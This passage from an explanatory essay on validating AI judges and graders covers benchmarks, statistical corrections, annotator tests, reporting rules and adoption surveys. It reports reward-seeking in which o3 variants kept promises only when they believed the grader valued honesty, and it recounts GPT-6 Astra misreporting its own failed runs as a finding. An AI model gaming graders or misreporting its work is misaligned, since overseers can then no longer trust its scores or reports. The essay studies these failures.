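The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the larger change came from believing the grader valued honesty. Its good behaviour in that condition seems to have depended on what it thought would earn a reward.

The researchers also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the supposed preferences concerned harmless matters of style, such as double or single quotation marks. On average, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users or developers as training went on, though the size of the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the model's choices changed little. In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b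 that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

These results suggest a limit on what better grading can achieve. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model can score well on an alignment test and still behave badly when it isn't being graded. The results concern graders in general, including programs that run tests, so they don't show that rubrics make reward-seeking worse. The study also used versions of o3 without safety training, so its results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

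### Evaluations still graded by people

Some benchmark developers tried rubrics and decided against them. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture and game design. In early trials, they found that an agent's work could satisfy every item on a detailed rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They also thought automated graders couldn't handle the work, since grading might mean watching a video, opening a 3D model or playing a game.

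Three evaluators instead compared each result with the original freelancer's work and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, far less than a GDPval comparison. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between evaluators and call the process highly reliable, but almost every project failed, so evaluators would often agree by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Their other test, in which evaluators compared two agents' work and could call it equal, is a better indication of reliability. Evaluators agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases. On the acceptance test, chance agreement became less likely as agents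 improved. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and at that rate random verdicts would agree only about half the time. Mazeika and colleagues had predicted that agreement would fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

The research group Epoch AI used a rubric but had people do the grading. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their workplace, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and scored the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because they would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

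In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader following a rubric might still give it a high score for running the experiment, analysing the data and stating a clear result, even though the result was wrong.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but when graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

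Hong also found that models preferred their own output to human work that people had judged to be better. In earlier experiments on self-preference, it was often unclear whether a model was biased or had written the better text. A company that used one of these models to judge whether the model's own draft was good enough to replace an employee's could therefore get the wrong answer.

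## Tests for when a model may replace a human annotator

A company can measure how often a model's verdicts are wrong before letting it grade the company's work. Researchers have proposed several statistical methods for this, all of which need some human labels. Some adjust the average score the model gives to account for its errors, and others test whether its labels are as good as a human annotator's. Even a model that passes such a test can fail on a different task or agree with people for the wrong reasons.

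### What a judge's errors do to a failure rate

Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 test questions. A judge catches 90% of the failures (its sensitivity) and passes 80% of the good answers (its specificity).

| | Judge says "fail" | Judge says "pass" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good answers | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 810 of the 1,000 answers, which is 81% agreement. But it reports a failure rate of 27% when the true rate is 10%, and two thirds of the failures it reports are false (180 of 270). The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. If the model failed on only 1% of questions, the same judge would report a failure rate of 20.7%, and about 96% of the failures it reported would be false.

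A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can undo this. Let f be the true failure rate, t the sensitivity and a the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. Then

reported rate = t × f + a × (1 − f) = a + (t − a) × f

and solving for f gives

f = (reported rate − a) / (t − a) = (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.10

In practice the researcher has to estimate t and a from human labels. With 100 labels, about ten of them failures, and 10,000 verdicts from the judge, the corrected failure rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The 100 human labels alone would give a margin of about 6 points, so the researcher would do better to ignore the judge.

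*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. The test converts the limit with the same formula, so 25% becomes 37.5% on the judge's scale, and then subtracts a margin for error. If the researcher knew t and a exactly, the judge in the example would have to report a failure rate below about 36.7% for the model to pass. If t and a were estimated from 100 human labels, the cutoff would drop to about 31%. Feng and colleagues prove that their test is more powerful than one using human labels alone only if the judge is good enough.

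The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new model's answers as on the answers people labelled. If the new model writes more clearly, the judge's false-alarm rate on its answers might be 10% instead of 20%. The judge would then flag 18% of the answers as failures, and the correction, still assuming 20%, would give a failure rate of −3%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version that lets error rates differ between kinds of output.

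### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average without estimating the two error rates separately. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large number of items, N, and people score a smaller random sample, n, which the judge scores too. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the estimate as

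estimate = judge's average on N items + (human average on n items − judge's average on n items)

The part in brackets measures the judge's bias. If the judge reports 27% failures on 10,000 answers, and on 500 others it reports 28% where people find 11%, the estimate is 27 + (11 − 28) = 10%. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it noisy:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(judge − human) / n

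The first term shrinks as the researcher collects more of the judge's scores, which are cheap, but the second shrinks only with more human labels. For the judge in the example, Var(judge − human) is 0.161, while the variance of the human labels is 0.09, so the plain method would be less precise than the human labels alone.

A later version fixes this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on n items + λ × (judge's average on N items − judge's average on n items)

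Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. For the judge in the example, which has 81% agreement, the best λ is about 0.32 when N is very large. With that λ, 100 human labels give the same precision as 129 would without the judge, which is a modest gain.

### Why a judge can at best halve the labels

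Dorner and colleagues worked out how much any such method can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the human ones, then each human label can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. They proved that no unbiased method can beat this limit when people label a random sample. They then proved that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers (and at least half the time). Such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

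Suppose a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge is also right about 90% of the answers. In a favourable case, the judge catches every wrong answer, and its only mistakes are rejections of correct ones. It then rejects 20% of the answers, half of them wrongly. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the model and judge both improve while following this pattern, that figure approaches the limit of 2 but never reaches it, because half of the judge's rejections are still wrong.

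This matters most for frontier models, the most capable ones available, because a new one may be better than every existing judge. If the only equally capable judge is the new model itself, and the test uses its answers as the key, it will mark all of them correct and the verdicts will contain no information. Questions at this level also need expensive experts. Halving the number of labels they must provide is useful, but a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 still needs at least 500.

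The limit has exceptions. Some answers are much easier to check than to produce, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades could cut the number of human labels needed to a quarter. Developers also test cheaper, weaker models, which a leading model may judge well. But in Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, pass-or-fail verdicts more than doubled the value of human labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped, though the gain stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models.

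Even a model that often agrees with people can replace only some of the human labels. In an evenly balanced contest between two chatbots, 85% agreement gives a correlation of 0.70, so adding the model's judgments makes each human label as informative as at most 1.96 human labels used alone. At 70%, GPT-4's agreement with people on closely matched chatbots in the MT-Bench study, that maximum falls to 1.19.

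Without correction, a judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and developers use its answers as the key. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets those 80 right plus 10 more. B is better, but it matches the key on only 90 questions while A matches it on 95, because every extra correct answer contradicts the judge. Soboroff warned search researchers about this ceiling. Dorner and colleagues produced such a reversal on MMLU. They created better hypothetical models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers, then graded them against GPT-4's answers.

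### The alternative annotator test

Many researchers want labels for a dataset rather than one average, so they need to know whether a model can do an annotator's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and treats the others as the standard. Suppose Ana and Ben call a restaurant review positive, Carl calls it negative, and the model calls it positive. When Carl is left out, the model matches both Ana and Ben while Carl matches neither, so the model wins. When Ana is left out, she and the model both match Ben but not Carl, so they tie, and the tie counts as a win for both.

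The researcher then calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that annotator if

model's share > person's share − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for running several tests at once, the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

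A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. With an allowance of 0.2, a model with a share of 75% would still win against an expert with a share of 90%, given enough items. The allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most, but researchers often hire experts because errors matter.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets. These are GPT-4o's results, with no examples in the prompt, on the five where annotators chose from a list of labels:

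| Task | Agreement between two people | GPT-4o's agreement with the majority | Annotators beaten | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How two words are related (16 options) | 33% | 38% | 4 of 8 | Pass |
| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 66% | 68% | 0 of 3 | Fail |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 69% | 63% | 3 of 4 | Pass |
| How climate articles frame the issue | 79% | 80% | 4 of 4 | Pass |
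| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 86% | 90% | 9 of 10 | Pass |

GPT-4o matched the majority only 38% of the time on the word task, but it passed because the crowd workers agreed with one another even less. A pass means that another annotator of the same kind would probably not give much better labels, but the model's labels may still be inaccurate.

MT-Bench was the only dataset on which all six models failed with every prompting method, although its agreement figures did much to make AI graders acceptable. The small sample may partly explain this. Each comparison had about two raters, so leaving one out usually left a single person as the standard.

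The test has a companion score, the average probability that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. This score usually ranked models as older measures did, but not on SummEval, the set of rated news summaries. There, Mistral scored 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.48, even though Mistral's ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o's. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to some ratings being much more common than others, and suggest an adjustment.

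Crowd workers often label different parts of a dataset, which makes it hard to leave one worker out and compare. *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not need the same annotators across items. It draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and tests whether the mixed labels agree with each other about as well as the all-human labels do. About 100 items are often enough.

### When both labels are reasonable

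Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge for their test always gives the majority's label. That is sensible if the minority made a mistake, but people can also disagree for good reasons. Suppose 60% of readers find a joke offensive and 40% don't. A judge that always answers "offensive" matches a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time. A judge that answers "offensive" at random 60% of the time reflects the range of opinion better, but matches a reader only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Choosing the judge with the higher agreement would hide the minority's view.

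The right test depends on what the labels are for. A website deciding whether to remove a joke needs one answer. A researcher who wants to know what share of readers would take offence needs the model to reproduce the split among raters, and should compare its answers with the full set of ratings instead of the majority vote.

Disagreement among annotators also makes the alternative annotator test harder to pass, since it is less clear whether the model or the person fits the others better. Calderon and colleagues think a failure can be useful because it may reveal unclear instructions or unsuitable annotators. But researchers can't tell from a failure alone whether the model is bad or the question has no single answer. The paper includes a variant that gives weight to minority opinions, and recommends developing other ways to check human labels on subjective tasks.

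### Validation on one task says little about the next

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* measured how much models' agreement with human annotators varies between tasks. The researchers tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels, and gave them the human raters' original instructions where these were available. GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.82 for steps in mathematical reasoning and 0.78 for recipes, but only 0.22 for one set of conversations. When it judged which answer followed an instruction, its kappa with the human labels was 0.84 on ordinary examples and 0.58 on adversarial ones.

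Results could change even within one task. For English-to-German translation, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.63 on data from the 2020 WMT contest and 0.22 on data from 2023. The researchers had no estimate of how consistent the 2023 raters were, so less reliable human scores may explain some of the drop.

The difficulty of the task for people did not fully explain the variation. In another set of conversations, GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was 0.05, while a single person's kappa with the combined human labels was 0.58. Some of the lowest scores, on safety and toxicity, are partly an artefact, because models often declined to judge these subjects and the researchers replaced the missing answers with random ones.

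On graded scales, models matched non-experts more closely than they matched experts. They also matched people better on human-written text than on machine-written text. Both patterns are a problem for anyone who validates a judge with crowd workers and then uses it to grade a chatbot's technical answers. The models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but *AltRA-Test* found in November 2026 that models passed only about half of its tests on real data, and that the result depended mainly on the task.

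A change of language can also make earlier validation irrelevant. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used AI judges in several languages or in languages with little training data. Of these, 23 checked the judge against human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes not in the language that needed checking. One team built a judge of conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a labelled dataset already existed.

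Another paper used GPT-4o as its only judge of Nepali text and cited earlier work on the languages GPT-4o covers instead of checking its verdicts. A third treated a model's preferences as the correct labels in 18 languages, including Yorùbá and Telugu. The review also cites evidence that this is risky. In one study of 25 languages, the judges' chance-corrected consistency averaged about 0.3 and was especially poor in languages with little data. In another, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when the people disagreed, especially in languages with little data and in those that don't use the Latin alphabet.

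The review recommends having humans check at least a small sample in each such language, and recording who the raters were and how well they knew the language and subject. These raters are hard to find, which is one reason researchers turn to AI judges.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Even a check on the right task can mislead if the human labels are easy to predict from something other than quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simple programs that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, to predict which of two answers a public dataset marked as better. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The programs were right 54.7% of the time on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both RewardBench and its successor, and 67.4% on the human votes in MT-Bench.

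On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 85% of the time. A program that understood nothing could beat guessing by about half as much as GPT-4 did, though the two samples differ. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 judged by surface features, but its agreement with these labels is weaker evidence against that possibility than the 85% suggests.

RewardBench tried to prevent a preference for long answers from raising a model's score. Chen and colleagues found that it had overcorrected, so that always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench did better by presenting every pair of answers in three different styles.

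People may also prefer longer answers because they are better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between length and human scores on SummEval. Correcting the judge for length on that dataset made it worse at finding the best summaries. The same correction helped on a dataset where length was unrelated to quality. Researchers therefore need human labels to decide whether to correct a judge, as well as to test it.

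Chen and colleagues also tested seven AI judges by asking them whether scientific claims went further than the evidence, then editing the claims. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order. Others made a claim broader or more confident, as when "may reduce pain in older patients" becomes "may reduce pain in all patients" or "reduces pain in older patients". Three people checked the edits, and the researchers kept those that a majority agreed had the intended effect.

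The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach. They changed it more often when an edit made a claim broader (38.3%) than when it made a claim more confident (26.2%). When an edit removed a word of caution such as "may", they changed their verdict 21% of the time. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of all the meaningful edits.

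Common checks, such as swapping the order of two answers or running a judge twice, measure only whether its verdict stays the same when it should. A judge that gave every text the same score would pass them. The size of the gap may be specific to this study, though. Most of the seven judges were small, inexpensive models, and the study set each judge's cut-off so that it ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits. A looser cut-off would have caught more real changes but raised more false alarms.

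### Reporting rules

Readers can apply these tests to a published result only if its authors say how they used the judge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes 28 reporting criteria for the documents AI companies publish about new models. The criteria cover tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team consulted 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere.

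When a model does the grading, the company's report should meet three criteria. It should name the model and describe any changes made to it, explain the grading process with an example prompt, and state whether anyone compared the model's grades with those of human experts or another automatic grader. For full credit on the third criterion, the report should include a measure of agreement. The paper's sample answer describes three microbiologists who regraded a random 10% of 1,920 answers, with a correlation of about 0.8. All of this information has to appear in the company's report, so a benchmark's original validation study doesn't count unless the report reproduces it.

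A company can still get full credit on that point without any human check if it compares two automatic graders or briefly explains why it did no validation. McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard measures the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. It would let readers see that a company had used a grader as ground truth, but it would not prevent the company from doing so.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the process, with 45 questions on five cards. Researchers would record what quality they want to measure, why they chose their criteria, which prompts and models they tried before choosing the final judge, and how they tested it. They would also record whether a judge should evaluate that quality at all and when they plan to retest or retire the judge. Chehbouni and colleagues object that researchers often assume earlier studies have validated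 a judge for every setting. The cards set no minimum level of agreement, because the level needed depends on the task.

There is little sign yet that developers follow either set of rules. McCaslin and colleagues scored several existing company reports, but only to check that their criteria were clear, and *LLJ Cards* appeared only in September 2026. Similar rules have caught on at machine learning conferences. NeurIPS, one of the main ones, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and others adopted such standards and required authors to meet them. But AI companies publish their own model reports, so no conference can make them follow STREAM.

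## Adoption, incentives and objections across the field

Rules for reporting on AI judges would matter less if most researchers already checked their judges. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, measured how many do. They collected 14,171 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at four language-processing conferences, and analysed the 3,334 on open-ended text generation, such as dialogue, translation and summaries. Fewer than 1% of these papers used an AI judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, when more papers used an AI judge than human evaluation.

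### How Yang and colleagues counted

Reading that many papers closely would take people years, so Yang and colleagues used language models. Three openly available models read each paper and answered four yes-or-no questions, including whether the researchers had used a model as a judge and whether people had evaluated the output. Yang and colleagues took the majority answer to each question. For papers on text generation, a fourth model then checked the answers against the full text. The whole process cost about $50, or roughly a third of a cent per paper.

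Eleven researchers tested the method by labelling 110 papers themselves. The models had found every paper that used a judge and every paper that used human evaluation, but about one in six of the papers they listed under judges did not use one, and one in four of those listed under human evaluation had none. If the final figures contained errors at those rates, the true shares for 2025 would be about 39% for judges and 32% for human evaluation. Judges are more common than human evaluation with or without this correction, which is probably too large because most of the mistakes about human evaluation involved papers that were not about text generation, and a later filter removed many of those.

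### How many papers checked their judge

Of the 3,334 papers, 679 used a judge, and 254 of those (37%) explicitly compared it with people. Another 179 included human evaluation but reported no comparison. In about three quarters of these, people and the judge rated at least one of the same qualities, so the researchers probably already had the data to compare them. The remaining 246 papers had no human evaluation, so the judge served as ground truth unless the researchers had some other check, such as an answer key.

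The 37% figure is approximate. Pairs of researchers who read the same 90 papers agreed only 76% of the time (kappa 0.45) on whether each paper had compared its judge with people. The survey also looked for comparisons made within the paper, so it would presumably count a paper that relied on someone else's comparison as unvalidated. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), for example, used Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o to judge dialogues and cited another study, in which the older GPT-4 matched human evaluators about 66% of the time. It acknowledges that newer models might be expected to do better but that no follow-up had confirmed this.

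Even the papers that compared AI judges with human graders often found weak agreement on specific qualities. In 70 papers that people read in full, judges' scores had moderately high correlations with human scores for overall quality, but the typical correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower. A researcher who validates a judge on overall quality and then reports its fluency scores therefore has little evidence that those scores match human judgment.

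### Whether judges replaced people

Yang and colleagues concluded that the rise of model judges does not mean that judges replaced people, even though the share of human evaluation fell. After adjusting for year, task and conference, they found that papers using a judge were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as papers without one (95% interval 1.16 to 1.41).

Part of that association arises because validating a judge requires human ratings. Researchers who take evaluation seriously may also be more likely to use both. The regression can't show what any of them would have done without judges. Yang and colleagues describe a possible substitution effect in dialogue, summarisation and question answering, where human evaluation dipped or dropped sharply as judges spread. After adjustment, human evaluation was 14% lower in 2025 than in 2020, with an interval that only just excludes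 no change. The survey is good evidence against the claim that each new judge displaced a panel of people, but it doesn't settle whether judges made it easier for the field as a whole to do without human evaluation.

AI judges have not displaced older metrics. About 95% of the papers still used an automatic metric, and more than 80% of translation papers reported BLEU. Translation researchers hardly used judges before 2025, but only 26% of their papers had human evaluation. Researchers were already reporting scores without saying what they measured before AI judges came into use. In a sample of 50 papers, two readers agreed in only 21% of cases that the authors had said what quality a metric measured.

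### Documented incentives

Researchers openly give cost and speed as reasons for using AI judges. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the method as cost-effective and "effortlessly scaled", and suggests it for peer review, where submissions have grown sharply. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that human grading is slow and expensive and that the number of evaluations is growing. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical study in which a model cut evaluation time by 96% compared with human experts. These incentives are strong even for careful researchers, since a developer can't wait weeks to learn whether a change worked.

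Researchers also cite repeatable scores as a reason to use AI judges, and HarmBench's developers trained a downloadable judge partly to provide them. But many researchers use judges that a company can withdraw. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* lists the judges in 33 multilingual papers, of which 26 used an OpenAI model and only one combined the verdicts of several judges. Once OpenAI retires a model, as it did with AlpacaEval's judge, other researchers can no longer rerun tests that used it.

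When BLEU was the standard metric, reviewers encouraged its use. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the field's main conferences, now tells reviewers to question LLM judges that haven't been validated. "LLM-only evaluation without validation" is the first methodological issue on its list of common problems in papers, and reviewers are told to ask whether a judge's reliability "in this context" has enough support. ACL Rolling Review also invites them to object when a paper justifies its method by citing an unsound precedent, which could apply to a paper that defends its judge only by citing the 80% agreement from the MT-Bench study.

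These instructions leave the decision to each reviewer. In his 2026 history of the field, Reiter writes that reviewers often show little interest in whether a metric is valid or an experiment rigorous. He has decades of experience, but this is his impression. Nobody in these sources has measured how often reviewers reject papers for using an unchecked judge.

### Inferred incentives

It is easy to document the pressure to publish, but hard to document how it affects the choice of judge. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) and an earlier letter from its editors, submissions rose by 62% between the January and May 2026 rounds, from 10,518 to 17,087, while the number of qualified reviewers rose by 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636. Some rounds are always busier than others, however. From October, the organisers limited each author to 20 submissions per round,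 with at most five as first author.

An author with a dozen papers in progress has reason to prefer an evaluation that takes an afternoon, and an overloaded reviewer has less time to question it. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers have neglected in-depth evaluation in the race for incremental improvements. Reiter also thinks the pressure encourages "quick and dirty" work. This is plausible, but the surge of 2026 can't explain the adoption that Yang and colleagues measured, because it came after the period they surveyed. The most direct testimony about motive concerns BLEU. In *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, Reiter recalls a senior researcher who agreed that such metrics meant little but used them because they made it easy to publish papers and win grants.

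AI companies also have an interest in how researchers evaluate models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites a finding that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Reiter says that companies such as OpenAI fund much of the research on evaluation, although they want their own systems to do well. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as an important marketing tool and criticises a deal between OpenAI and the research group Epoch AI as damaging to trustworthy benchmarking. The same companies sell the models that researchers use as judges. If a judge favours text from its own family, as several earlier experiments found, the company whose model becomes the standard judge gains an advantage without doing anything.

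The claim that companies deliberately steer researchers towards flattering methods is harder to show. Reiter "strongly" suspects it and says vendors treat evaluation as marketing, but he offers no direct evidence. The history of the method partly counts against the claim. University groups in Zurich, Berkeley and Stanford did much to popularise AI graders in 2023, while OpenAI's own researchers measured how reward models fail and kept human experts for GDPval's main result. Academic groups had their own reasons to use AI graders, because they could not afford the human labels that companies were buying and the graders let them compete.

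### Four assumptions about judges

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), Chehbouni and colleagues argued that researchers had adopted AI judges before examining four assumptions: that judges can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they can work at any scale and that they are cheap.

Researchers usually support the claim that an AI judge can replace human raters by showing that its scores correlate with theirs. Chehbouni and colleagues object that inconsistent definitions weaken this comparison, as in the SummEval studies. They also cite work suggesting that the correlation can look artificially high when the human raters are uncertain.

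Defenders can answer that poor human ratings are also a reason to distrust human evaluation, and that a judge only has to do as well as the people a researcher would otherwise hire. A better answer is to test the judge against something other than a third party's opinion. Microsoft did this with Bing users' judgments of their own searches, and GPT-4 predicted them better than the company's employees did. Few researchers have such data, so the objection still applies to most tasks.

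Chehbouni and colleagues support their doubts about capability with more direct evidence, citing experiments in which judges interpreted a criterion differently from the definition in the prompt or mixed up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Judges' explanations of their verdicts can make them seem trustworthy, but the studies that Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed tested whether the explanations were coherent or stable, not whether they gave the real basis for the verdict. In one study of safety judges, small changes to harmful answers led a judge to classify up to 100% of them as safe. In another, adding an apology could make unsafe text look harmless.

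Defenders of AI judges can reply that checking an answer is often easier than writing one, and that models keep improving. Stronger models made better judges on PaperBench, and much of the evidence against judges comes from models that are now old. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested whether the problem persists in newer judges, using about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, including leading models from April 2026. On MT-Bench, every judge's agreement was 33 to 41 points lower after correcting for chance.

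That gap shows that raw agreement overstates how well judges distinguish between answers. It does not show that they are worse than people, because agreement between two people would shrink under the same correction. More troubling, judges' rankings shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks. Better models probably make better judges on average, but a researcher who picks the top judge on one benchmark may get a mediocre one for the next task.

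Chehbouni and colleagues worry more about how AI judges' verdicts are used than about how many there are. Developers use judges to generate training data, label preferences, supply rewards and test the finished model. If related models do all of these jobs, an error at one stage may look like success at the next. Researchers also tend to validate judges on public benchmarks, which may have been in the judges' training data. Chehbouni and colleagues say that nobody has thoroughly measured how much this inflates the results.

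Someone who favours large-scale automatic grading can accept all of this and still use human labels to correct the automatic ones. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a project at the National University of Singapore that used 14 judges. When researchers rejected an output if at least four judges called it invalid, the largest error in the results was 2.8%. A statistical correction based on about 200 person-hours of human labelling reduced the largest error to 1.2%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many human labels a study needs for a given precision. It accepts replacing human raters entirely in low-stakes settings where the quality being measured is well defined, but treats expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

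This is a good answer as long as researchers collect the human labels. A company can easily spare two hundred hours, but that is a lot of time for a doctoral student. When the judge is no better than the model it grades, statistical corrections can at most halve the number of human labels required.

Chehbouni and colleagues concede that AI judges generally cost less than people, but object that the price doesn't reflect the income crowd workers lose or the energy and water that large models use. They compare the enthusiasm for judges with that for Amazon Mechanical Turk, which researchers had earlier praised in similar terms. Later work reported that the quality of Mechanical Turk data had declined despite attention checks and screening, and that pay was extremely low. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues add that judges remove some "good friction", because organising a panel of people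 forces a researcher to write instructions and decide what the ratings mean, whereas anyone can ask a model for a score from 1 to 10.

The best defense of AI judges is that their low cost makes some research possible. Yang and colleagues could not have paid people to read 14,171 papers, but for $50 they had AI models do it and produced the strongest evidence so far that researchers neglect validation. They also checked the models on that task. AI judges can spare people from reading traumatic material, although Chehbouni and colleagues argue that better working conditions would help those workers more than losing their jobs. The money saved on routine ratings could also pay for experts, but it is less clear whether researchers have spent it that way. The survey found that human evaluation became less common, but did not measure the quality of that evaluation.

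Chehbouni and colleagues still see AI judges as a valuable opportunity that requires better evaluation practice, and they do not call for an end to their use.

### Reiter's three kinds of human evaluation

Ehud Reiter had criticised BLEU for almost two decades before AI judges appeared, and he welcomed them. In a 2023 blog post, *Future of NLG evaluation*, he expected models to replace BLEU and the poorer kind of human evaluation, in which crowd workers rate texts on a scale. He thought this would be an improvement if researchers established where judges agree with careful human evaluation and what they miss. He had recently heard a speaker from OpenAI call GPT-4 the best tool for evaluating its own output, with no evidence except that a few examples had looked good.

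A year later, in *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, he divided human evaluation by what the participants do. Models can mostly replace students and crowd workers who rate texts for common qualities such as clarity. These raters are seldom typical of the system's users, and many of the studies are badly designed. Models can only partly replace experts who mark individual errors, because experts first have to work out what kinds of error to look for. Models cannot replace studies of a system's effects in real use, such as whether smokers quit or doctors work faster.

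The evidence since then mostly supports Reiter on crowd ratings. ChatGPT easily beat crowd workers in the Zurich study, though a well-managed crowd later came within about two points of GPT-4. His view of expert annotation is more disputable. In 2024 he doubted that models could have found the errors legal experts had identified in AI-written legal texts, but he did not test this. HealthBench's grader has since agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. But physicians had written the grading criteria beforehand, which is the order Reiter recommends.

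In 2026 Reiter strengthened his case for measuring real effects by citing a randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues of language models that answer health questions. The models did well when they received a written description of the case or when another model played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often explained their problems in a confused way. A researcher who relied on the simulated patients would have got a misleadingly favourable result, however accurately a judge had graded the answers.

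Reiter's forecasts were less successful. In 2023 he hoped that by 2025 BLEU would be "ancient history" and that leading papers would be expected to include high-quality human evaluation. AI judges spread as he predicted, but researchers used them alongside BLEU instead of replacing it. In 2025 he considered careful AI judging much better than BLEU and said it often predicted real usefulness to some degree. By 2026 he was complaining that many researchers used judges without checking them. That June, in a second post titled *Future of NLG evaluation*, he blamed a research culture that tolerates poor experiments and hoped that fields such as medicine would demand better ones.

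### The cases compared

In most cases in this history, the people who introduced a grader compared it with human judgments on their own task. The evidence tends to be weaker when other researchers later apply the grader to new models or subjects and cite the original comparison. Many critics also work on the methods they criticise. In search research, for example, Dietz and colleagues included people from universities and industry who wanted rules for using AI judges, and some of them had helped build one.

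| Case | What the grader replaced | Main evidence offered | Validated on the same task? | Who objected |
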